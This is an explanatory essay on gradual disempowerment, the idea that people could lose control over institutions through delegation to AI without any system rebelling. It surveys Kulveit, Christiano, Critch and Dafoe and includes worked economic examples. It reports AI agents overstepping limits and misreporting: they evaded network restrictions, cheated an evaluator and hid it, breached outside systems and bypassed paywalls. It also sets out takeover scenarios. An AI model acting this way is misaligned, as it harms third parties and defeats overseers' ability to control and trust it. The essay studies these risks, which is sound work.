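# Can AI systems escape human control without any single system acting autonomously?

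## What it means to lose control when no machine rebels

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" usually means that a highly capable system pursues an aim nobody gave it, and its operators try to stop it and fail. A smaller literature describes a slower process in which AI systems keep doing what their owners deployed them to do. Firms, agencies and households hand work to AI because the systems do it well. After enough of these decisions, people can no longer change the course of the institutions they live under. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step.

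Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate dangers. By October 2026, the gradual kind had reached general readers through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Safety engineers already knew a related idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems can fail disastrously even when each component seems to work as intended, because small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw. Unlike the accidents Perrow had in mind, a gradual loss of control might go unnoticed.

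### Control, formal and practical

Much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Whoever is in control must also be able to change the goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of regulation by feedback, calls requisite variety. The people and systems doing the work must also have goals reasonably close to the overall ones. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, just as a driver who skids on ice loses control of the car without anyone else taking over.

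Control here means people's practical ability to set goals for a system or institution, check what it does, and change or stop it. Formal control is the legal or nominal right to decide, whether or not anyone can use it.

In a hypothetical benefits office, 40 caseworkers each handle 25 files a day, for a total of 1,000. The agency then delegates 90% of the files to an AI system. Delegating here means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review. Four caseworkers handle the remaining 100 files. The system applies the eligibility rules as written, and costs fall.

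Suppose a new minister dislikes how the system treats some group of claimants and wants it switched off. She has the legal right to do that, but it would leave 900 files a day undone. If rehiring and training take 250 working days, 225,000 files will pile up before the new staff can start. Forty caseworkers would then only keep pace with new arrivals. Ten more, together clearing 250 old files a day, would need another 900 working days to finish the backlog. The minister will probably leave the system on, because many of those files belong to households waiting for rent money.

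The office has become institutionally dependent on the system. It could still legally switch the system off, but it can no longer do its work without it. It is also less able to check the system's decisions. If the four remaining caseworkers dropped their own files and only reviewed automated decisions, at their usual pace they would cover one in nine.

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, went through something similar. As Chin and colleagues recount, it reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. A company can therefore reverse course, but Klarna's position was easier than the minister's because it could still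 find people who knew the job, and a late answer about a payment rarely causes anyone to lose their home. Trained people would be harder to find if every firm in the industry had automated at once.

Keeping people in the approval chain does not guarantee practical control either. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, the slogan came from a generative AI tool. Seven people reportedly signed off on the campaign over four stages of approval. Some signed without opening the attachments, and none raised the date as a problem. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

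Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish two kinds of control that are easy to confuse in such cases. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. The minister has the authority and perhaps the information, but she lacks time, because the harm from stopping starts on the first morning and the replacement staff arrive a year later.

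### Acting autonomously

"Autonomous" is confusing here because engineers use it in a different sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomy as a property of a deployment, meaning the extent to which a system can select and carry out actions with limited human intervention. By that measure the benefits system is highly autonomous, since it settles hundreds of files a day with nobody watching. The question of control without rebellion needs a stricter definition, under which a system acts autonomously only when it pursues a course that no person or institution assigned, so software running unattended on an assigned task doesn't qualify, however long it runs.

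AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, do sometimes exceed their instructions. The most serious case that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe ran from May to July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

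Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. A few of these cases are borderline under the strict definition, because a model that bypasses a paywall to finish its assignment is still pursuing the goal it was given, even though it ignores the limits on how to do so.

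The OpenAI incident also fits poorly with the paper that recounts it, which argues that AI does not take control and that organisations give it away one delegation at a time. The poor fit is that agents that break into another company's systems have taken something. The argument better describes the weeks between May and July, when the people who could have intervened did not know they had a reason to.

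So nobody can say that AI systems always stay within their instructions. Whether people could lose control even if every system did is still an open question. It deserves separate treatment because the remedies differ. Making every agent obey would not help the benefits office, whose system already does.

### Whether, whose, and for how long

The question has three parts: whether people lose control at all, whether most people lose it or everyone does, and whether they can get it back. Evidence on one part does not settle the others.

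Delegation by itself does not answer the first part. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, yet people are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were because they can buy matches. A loss at a low level need not reach the higher ones. Staff in an office may forget how to process files by hand while the legislature still decides who deserves support. Delegation becomes a problem when the help disappears after people have lost the skill. In one of the randomised trials Chin and colleagues cite, people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of test problems after the researchers withdrew it, against 73% for people who had never had one. This result makes the benefits-office story more believable, but it covers only individuals over a short period and is not evidence about whole institutions.

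The second part depends on whose control is at stake. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a holder and a level, so one group can have it while another has lost it. In the benefits office, 36 caseworkers have lost their jobs, and claimants no longer have a person to argue with. The minister may have gained control, because if she wants a stricter eligibility rule, it can apply to 900 files the next morning, with no staff to retrain or persuade. This shift of control to a few people is usually called power concentration, and it is a different outcome from one in which the minister has lost control too.

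The same paper also defines loss of control for humanity as a whole. Because humanity has no central authority and no agreed list of objectives, its control can only be a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. People lose that capacity as local delegations build up, even if many of them are sensible. The paper's best counterexample to the objection that humanity never had this capacity, and so cannot lose it, is the ozone layer. Scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer began to recover. This one success shows that humanity had some capacity of this kind that it could lose, though not that the capacity is strong or general.

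On the third part, Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard. They define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful human influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence, temporary delegation and interruptions of control that eventually end do not meet that standard. They also distinguish how much effective influence people have at a given time, measured from 0 to 1, from the probability that people avoid permanent loss once some hazardous process is under way. A society could score low on the first measure and high on the second.

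By this standard the benefits office can still recover control, though doing so would be slow and expensive. Failing to recover it by a particular date would not prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why the means of restoring control would remain unavailable, which is much harder than showing that an institution has become dependent.

### Drift and reverse adaptation

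The worry is older than modern AI. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the fear that technology has escaped its makers. Winner rejected the idea that machines have a will of their own. Comparing technology to a car, he argued that the relation between driver and car no longer worked as people assumed, but that this did not mean "that there is no one at the wheel".

One of Winner's terms for this was technological drift. People develop many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi reindeer herders of northern Finland. In the 1960s they took up the snowmobile because it made herding faster. They could now complete the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept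 the animals tame. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their stock and left herding altogether. A community that had been highly equal soon had clear winners and losers. Nobody had chosen these results when the herders adopted the snowmobile. But Winner also conceded that people could have foreseen and prevented many unintended consequences, such as rising city noise, so some drift looks more like neglect than something unavoidable.

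His other term, reverse adaptation, describes a more serious problem, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Winner pointed to American schools, where teachers warned that writing would be neglected because the computer-scored college entrance tests did not measure it. He saw the same pattern in large organisations that outlive their purpose. After the Moon landings, for example, NASA looked for new missions that would keep its teams and equipment together. In the benefits office, reverse adaptation would begin when officials wrote eligibility rules around the facts that the system processes easily, and began to judge decisions by their speed. Every check would then find the system working well, because the standard had changed to fit it. People could still turn the system off, but they would be less and less able to see why they might want to.

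Winner gave examples of reverse adaptation but did not count cases, so his book does not show how common it is or how often people undo it. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for a related pattern, in which technical systems become harder to shape as they grow. Neither idea settles whether AI would cause a larger or more lasting loss of control than earlier technologies did, and writers hold four main views on that question.

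Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and will drift away from human interests once AI can take people's place. Another view, drawing on a 2019 scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that competition pushes firms and states to keep delegating to AI even when they would rather not. Some critics of both views reply that AI that reliably does what its users want leaves those users in charge and can help them stay there. Others argue that societies have often resisted, regulated and redirected powerful technologies, and can do the same with AI.

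## The view that institutions drift once they stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that large institutions have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. Economies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to hold and spread them. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions would no longer need people. They would go on growing and competing with less and less reason to look after anyone, even if no AI ever disobeyed an instruction.

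The other members of the group are Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who has since defended and qualified the argument at length. The group first published the argument in January 2025. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning published a revised version, *Position* (2025), as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than new results. The case rests on reasoning and historical examples, so its strength depends on whether each of its six claims holds.

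1. People take part in large systems, such as governments and economies, which shape everyone's future. These systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so. This is an empirical claim about the present.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned with people: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought. This is also empirical, but hard to test, because (as the authors admit) nobody has ever seen a society without that reliance.
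3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively. The bad incentives are observable today, and the rest is a prediction.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others. The dependence is observable. That it will do more harm than good is a prediction.
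6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This is the largest prediction of all.

Some readers who share the worry think *Gradual Disempowerment* overstates how well today's institutions work. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions are already failing and collective judgement is already declining, and that dependence on AI will take root faster as a result. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI commentator Zvi agrees with nearly everything in the original paper but thinks institutions often do a terrible job and survive because modern economies have so much to spare. He also responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans were ever in control. Zvi answers that no single body was, but that human preferences, though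 weighted very unequally, still did most to shape events.

A harsher judgment of today's institutions weakens the argument less than one might expect. Duvenaud thinks citizens have very weak control over their states. If he is right, something besides voting must explain why life in many countries is decent. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the explanation is states' need for their people.

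### What people gain by being needed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit levers, which people use on purpose to change an outcome, from an implicit pull, which works without anyone intending it. People use explicit levers when they vote, boycott a brand or go on strike. The implicit pull is at work when a state that needs tax revenue has to leave people healthy and free enough to earn, or when a firm that needs good engineers has to put up with some of what they want.

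In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that runs a podcast, Duvenaud said, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," and gave examples from Canada. He thinks public-health officials there would have preferred longer COVID-19 lockdowns, and that the government relented because it needed people to get out and run the economy. During a dangerous fire season, New Brunswick banned even walks in the woods but let industry carry on. These are his interpretations, and impatient voters may have done as much as the economy to end the lockdowns. Still, the examples illustrate how economic needs constrain a government, whoever wins the election.

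People whom institutions no longer need can't simply rely on strikes, elections and protests to influence them, because these also weaken when people aren't needed. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer can't do without the strikers. A lost election removes a government because officials, police and soldiers act on the result. When Canadian truckers objected to a vaccine rule during the pandemic, they drove to the capital and honked their horns there for a few weeks. They could do this because they had trucks, which Duvenaud expects nobody will have in future.

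The pull is also weaker than control. A medieval lord who depended on his peasants' harvest had to keep them alive, but they did not decide his policy. The argument is therefore about losing protection as well as influence, and people can have one without the other. Duvenaud seems to care more about protection. He says a machine government would not scare him much if it still needed people, but a human government that could do without them would scare him a great deal.

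### The economy, culture and the state

The economic part of the argument starts from two figures. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, the total value of what the country produces, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because people spend their wages. Most production is for households, and most of them have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

Suppose a simplified economy has an output of 100 and no taxes or trade. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners earn 40, spend a quarter of it and invest the rest, so household spending comes to 70. Now suppose AI cuts wages to 10 and raises the owners' income to 90, while each group still spends the same share of its income. Workers spend 10, owners spend 22.5, and household spending falls to 32.5. The owners invest the other 67.5 in machines, power stations and data centres. Every owner is human and every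 AI obeys its owner, yet the share of output that people consume has fallen by more than half. If output also triples, households together consume more than before (97.5 against 70), but workers consume half as much.

The usual reply is that there is always more work to do. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, implies that people should be employable at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks people may be more trouble to employ than their work is worth. Firms don't hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, though doing so is also illegal. He expects adults to end up in much the same position, so that using a human surgeon would seem about as responsible as letting a child help out on Take Your Kid to Work Day. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that this would eventually happen but thought it might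 take quite a while, because machines may have to be well above human level before people can't find jobs at all.

Human skill could decline before AI can replace it, because people decide whether to invest in skills based on what they expect. Training a doctor, for example, takes a decade or more. A student who thinks AI will do most diagnosis by the time she qualifies may choose another career, and a medical school that expects the same may admit fewer students. If enough of them act on this forecast, there will be too few doctors, and hospitals will need the AI even if it turns out worse than expected. Kulveit and colleagues count this anticipatory disinvestment among the ways people could lose their economic role before machines can fully fill it.

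Wiblin called culture the least fleshed-out part of the argument, and Duvenaud credits it mainly to Kulveit. It treats beliefs, habits and norms as things that spread from person to person, with the best spreaders surviving. They have always needed human hosts, which limited how harmful they could be. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, believed in no violence and no sex, and is no longer around. (A crusade against them also had a good deal to do with it.)

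An AI system that writes, talks and remembers can also pass on ideas. AI agents could spread norms among themselves that no person holds or would want, and people would absorb some of them in conversation. Duvenaud sees an early sign of how attached people can become to AI systems in OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. So many users had formed intense relationships with the older model that the company reversed its decision. He concedes that this was not itself disempowerment, because people wanted the model and got it, but it makes him think that people will campaign to give resources to AI.

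As long as people have money, though, someone will make films and songs that people like. Duvenaud agrees that a niche for such work could last if people keep their property, but he expects it to be tiny compared with what machines produce for one another, and easily overrun. The cultural argument therefore depends heavily on the economic one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage that is easier to imagine. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants shift their teammates' judgement, a team's output may reflect values that people working alone would not have chosen. The team may still win because it is faster or more capable. Important work could then drift away from human values even with a person involved in every piece of it.

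States need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, and those people can refuse. A conscript may refuse to fire on a crowd and a clerk may quietly lose a file, while an automated army or office would do as instructed. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. Duvenaud adds that if someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can call a soldier they know to find out whether it is true. They would have no soldier to call if a few people held the administrator rights to a robot army.

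He cites a historical account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s, despite resistance from its elites, because mass armies with muskets were beating older kinds of army. If states invested in their people because of military need, they might stop when that need ends. But courts, parties and habits now protect rights that began as a military convenience, and we can't conclude from the origins of those rights that they would disappear with the original need. Norway and Saudi Arabia both draw on oil wealth but treat their citizens very differently.

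Zvi accepts the conclusion about states but doesn't think the tax link is crucial. Many people who pay no income tax can vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working, which he thinks the six claims understate.

Duvenaud also expects unemployment to make governments less able to tolerate protest. He imagines 30% or 40% of people with a great deal of free time and an income that depends on politics. Many would become something like full-time activists, and the government would take away their means of protest because it could not survive the constant upheaval. Wiblin doubted that leaders would feel forced to do this while the public still had wealth and an interest in defending its rights. Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and coordinate to avoid it.

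### Why one system might not repair another

Drift in one system need not be disastrous if another system can correct it. For example, people can vote to tax the owners of AI if wages collapse, and newspapers can expose politicians who stop listening to the public.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between systems can work for or against human interests. Firms restrained by laws can lobby for the laws they want, and governments can shape the public opinion that might shame them, especially with AI. A firm that profits from replacing staff can spend some of the profit on persuading politicians and the public, so that the next replacement is easier.

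They also argue that a repair in one system tends to shift the burden to another, as redistribution would. In the stylised economy, wages had fallen from 60 to 10. A tax of about 56% on the owners' 90 would raise 50, which the state could pay to the workers. Workers would again have 60 and owners 40, the same distribution as before AI, but workers would now get five-sixths of their income from a single payer. A worker with a bad employer can look for another one or walk out with her colleagues, but if she lives on a state payment she has nothing to withhold and the state no longer needs her taxes, so any new budget could cut her income.

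A constitution could guarantee the payment, but judges and officials would have to enforce it. If the state had replaced many of them with its own AI systems, enforcement would depend instead on a culture in which citizens notice a breach and care enough to act.

Duvenaud worries about the politics of such a payment. People who earn their own living lose little when a neighbour does well, but when they share a fixed fund, one group's gain is another's loss. Each group then has a reason to argue that its way of life deserves more money than others, and the government has to take sides. The government would also have to decide who qualifies. A payment for every child, with no limit on family size, would strain the fund until the state either cut the payment or began to regulate births.

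However, a burden that shifts doesn't necessarily grow. Pensioners live largely on transfers and can't strike, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners have votes and children who work, so they are better placed than a whole population nobody needs. Still, their example suggests that people can depend on the state for decades without being neglected.

The shifting burden is also the closest *Position* comes to explaining why the loss would last, which it calls "effectively irreversible". To count a loss as permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki require an explanation of why every realistic means of recovery would stay out of reach. Under *Position*'s argument, people would have to recover through the same economy, culture and state that had stopped responding to them. That explains why recovery would be hard, but it would rule out recovery only if all three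 had drifted so badly at once that none was still responsive enough to start repairing the others.

### From a smaller share to real want

People could gradually lose influence over society and still live comfortably, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. Much of the disagreement about the paper concerns how a society would get from relative to absolute disempowerment.

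Douglas's *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects* lists among the most prominent objections that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy that grows by 30% a year, and their share falls by a fifth each year. Their income still rises by 4% a year, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. After 20 years the economy is 190 times its original size, and people receive about 1.2% of the income, which is a little more than twice what they started with. Most economic statistics would look very good, even though people would have almost no say in what the economy produced.

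The larger danger depends almost entirely on whether people's share of income has a floor, because people go without only if the share keeps falling after growth slows. If land or energy runs short and growth drops to 5% a year, while the share still falls by a fifth each year, human income shrinks by 16% a year. Within five years people are poorer than they were at the start. They may lose access to food and housing sooner if machines have bid up the price of land and power. If the share instead settles at 1%, people keep receiving 1% of an enormous economy.

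Property rights are the obvious protection for people whose work is no longer needed. Douglas expects these rights not to hold by default, and complains that many existing models assume they will. Duvenaud is less certain. He describes a long, pleasant period in which people live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling, until it runs short of some basic resource. A family living well on an acre of land and producing nothing might then look "criminally decadent", because the energy that supports them could run perhaps millions of artificial minds that seem more deserving. Rising property taxes could push the family out without anyone seizing the land by force, just as property taxes already push some elderly people out of houses larger than they need.

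Wiblin objected that people would surely have secured an agreed part of the Earth by then, since it would be a tiny share of what an economy spreading into space could use. Duvenaud asked who the agreement would be with. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government that cared about monkeys might protect their forest, but if the city grew piecemeal, someone living next to the trees would always want a bit more land. He concludes that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also worries him because it could lock in a bad result if it went wrong.

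He told 80,000 Hours that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small income from the machine economy. He compares people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. That fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment, because they lost their position but did not generally starve. The original paper suggests that people could die out because human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms. Those resources would be a far smaller share of an economy 190 times as large, so for people to die out this way, they would also have to lose their claim to that small share.

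### Who would hold the influence

This view depends most on the claim that institutions have served people because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that only the need for people to take part has kept these systems reliably serving human interests. If laws, habits and ordinary affection also help, then losing that need would weaken people's protection without removing it. No society has ever been without this need, so nobody can yet measure how much it contributes.

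Even if the claim is entirely right, it doesn't identify who gains the influence that people lose. In the stylised economy, the owners' income rose from 40 to 90, and every machine did what its owner wanted. That is power concentration, which might be terrible for most people but would leave some people in control. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that the paper's scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

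The authors have since argued that companies, ministries and other organisations develop and deploy most AI, and will align it to the institution rather than to the people nominally in charge. A chief executive who asks the company's AI for advice may get advice that is good for the company. In Kulveit's view, leaders already serve their organisations about as much as they direct them, in exchange for money, status and a share of the power. One co-author has imagined a government whose internal AI receives a muddled set of directives. Factions fight over the wording until the system promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else permanently loses out. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds that AI developers may be deluding themselves about the "we" they expect AI to be aligned with.

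Duvenaud says the paper is about whether institutions stay aligned with people, and that it matters little whether a human or an AI heads them. He points to the British monarchy, which kept the throne while Parliament and the press gradually took over the real decisions. The example shows that formal control can outlast practical control. But the monarchs lost their power to other people, so it does not show how all people could lose power.

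Douglas adds that it is a mistake to reduce the argument to competition. Societies already contain patterns that increase their own influence, and these can spread even without rivals. He asks which problems would remain under a world government strong enough to regulate competition, and mentions coalition-building, sycophancy and vote-buying within that government.

Zvi thinks the paper needs an unstated seventh assumption, that owners will gradually lose practical control of their AI systems. An owner who gives an AI a goal and leaves it alone will do better than one who keeps interfering, so over time most AI will run without much direction. An AI that spends years pursuing a profit target unsupervised is still pursuing a goal that somebody assigned, so this much loss of control could happen even if every AI obeys.

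Zvi goes further and expects many AI systems to have no owner at all. Duvenaud also doubts that the most productive beings in an economy could go without legal personhood forever. Such systems would hold property and pursue their own aims. They would be acting autonomously in the strict sense, so a future that depends on them is not an example of people losing control while every system does only what somebody deployed it to do.

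Without such ownerless systems, everyone loses control only if institutions arise that no person can redirect. Shareholders and ministers would keep the formal right to change an AI's instructions, and they would have a strong selfish reason to use that right before they lost their own positions, unless using it would ruin the company or country they were trying to keep control of.

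## The view that competition forces people to delegate

Some writers expect that leaders who tried to take control back from AI would usually ruin their company or country, because rivals would overtake them. A firm that has people check every decision is slower and costs more to run than a rival that doesn't, and a state that insists on such checks may fall behind its neighbours. Everyone involved can foresee that people will lose control and still do better, for now, by delegating decisions to AI. This can happen even if the AI systems have no aims of their own.

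### Targets that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send more of the ones that persuade him. Trial and error is much less useful if the campaigner wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for, because there is no quick way to check whether that has succeeded. Police forces have the same problem, since they can count reported crimes far more easily than crimes they prevented. Organisations already tend to pursue what they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to make this tendency much stronger, because it can search enormous numbers of possible actions for the ones that raise a score.

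In his scenario, people give AI systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Companies pursue profit, at first by making things customers want and eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors still own shares in very profitable firms, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect.

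People notice the problems, and for a while they cope by choosing better measures and banning the worst tricks. Then this work also becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to AI and judge the results by yet another measure. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because many people are getting richer and it is reasonable to question whether the new arrangements are much worse than corporate lobbying or corrupt officials. Some states slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The scenario depends on their falling behind, because otherwise one cautious country could show the rest a better way to live.

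Christiano meant all this as a description of what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its user wants. An adviser that deceives an investor is not doing what the investor deployed it to do. A police chief who asks for fewer complaints and gets them, on the other hand, has an obedient system and a bad target. Only cases like the police chief's bear on whether people could lose control while every system does its assigned job. (The second half of the essay is about systems that seek influence for themselves, which is the more familiar kind of rebellion.)

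Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that society would stay half-controlled for long. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned, people will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-chasing on social media. If people have already lost the power to undo such things, they will soon lose almost all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover by machines would follow, perhaps within about a year, though he said he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter thought the proxies would fail less badly. An AI told to reduce reported crime might make the reporting forms longer, but people would spot this quickly and patch the system many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed.

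When the podcast AXRP (2021) asked Christiano about the longer run, he said people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes. They would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he mostly meant machines, would not want the changes reversed. But machines that resist their owners are acting autonomously in the strict sense, so this explanation of why the changes would be permanent relies on the rebellion that the view was meant to avoid assuming.

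### The production web

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, put competition at the centre of his account. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors are involved, and a robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to run its course whichever of them carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group keeps the same destination even when different people take the lead. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explains that in such cases an observer can learn more from the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, than from the choices of any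 particular firm.

Critch's main story begins with software that analyses a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that they can let it run their staff directly. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms close deals fastest and increasingly deal with one another, until mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Within a few years, most of its human workers have left with generous payoffs.

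Goods are now so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just placating them. By the time people agree that the web has to stop, they depend on it for basic needs and it is too well defended to shut down. The firms then deplete or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, and humanity dies out.

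Critch then retells the story with the steps rearranged. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms. In one retelling, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business and boom, and the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Officials who want to shut the web down find that they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. The ending stays the same because whenever one firm slows down, its competitors take its business. Critch concludes that making each AI system care about people is necessary but probably not enough, and that somebody also has to lower the competitive pressure or give the firms ways of dealing with one another that reward cooperation.

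In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why a firm would end up maximising production if its AI served its shareholders. Critch answered with the example of a company board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

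This version is a better example of losing control through obedience than the original story, because the AI gives up supervision on its board's orders. In the original, the firms' real objectives are opaque products of training that nobody chose. But the catastrophe is less likely to follow in this version, because the board members also need oxygen. An AI that even roughly serves its board should work to protect the air, including by negotiating with the other firms' AIs. Those negotiations would have to keep failing even when every party could see that it was about to die.

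### Selection over long periods

Critch's thermostat resembles a mechanism from the study of history that Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 and called military–economic adaptationism. Dafoe, by then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Historians had objected that technology does not force anyone to do anything and "merely opens the door". Dafoe replied that military and economic competition then forces people through it. In his account, many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

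Competition constrains people at several levels. A few people can build whatever they like in a workshop. If they want their way of living to last and spread, they need resources, so they have to compete economically, and sooner or later an armed neighbour may attack them. Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars who study single inventions closely find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems able to alter. Both can be right, because competition constrains people over long periods and at large scales but leaves them a lot of freedom in any one decision.

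Dafoe's main example is Japan, where, he says, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted about 200 years, partly because the sea protected Japan. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon. After some 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to learn all of the West's industrial skills. Japan had managed to refuse a powerful technology, but only until outsiders forced it to change course.

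Selection was also slow in Europe. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asked why sovereign territorial states displaced city-states and leagues of trading cities. All three were viable at the start of the fourteenth century, and the city-based forms did very well at first. States had displaced them by about the middle of the seventeenth century, partly because states were better at waging war and keeping their promises, and partly because people defected to states or copied them. This took around 350 years, so Dafoe's mechanism is of very little use for predicting whether a particular ministry will automate its benefits office next year, especially since the office has no rival.

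Dafoe accepts that military competition is much weaker now than it was for most of history. He adds that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics, and that people often act on a threat before it arrives. If AI lets a leading country or firm pull ahead within years, selection could also become much faster, but cases that took centuries can't show that it will.

### A game between two firms

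A simple game shows why two firms that use AI to make decisions might drop human review although both would rather keep it. Each firm chooses whether to have people review its AI's decisions. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

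If the rival keeps review, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Dropping review pays better either way, so in a single round both firms drop it and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it.

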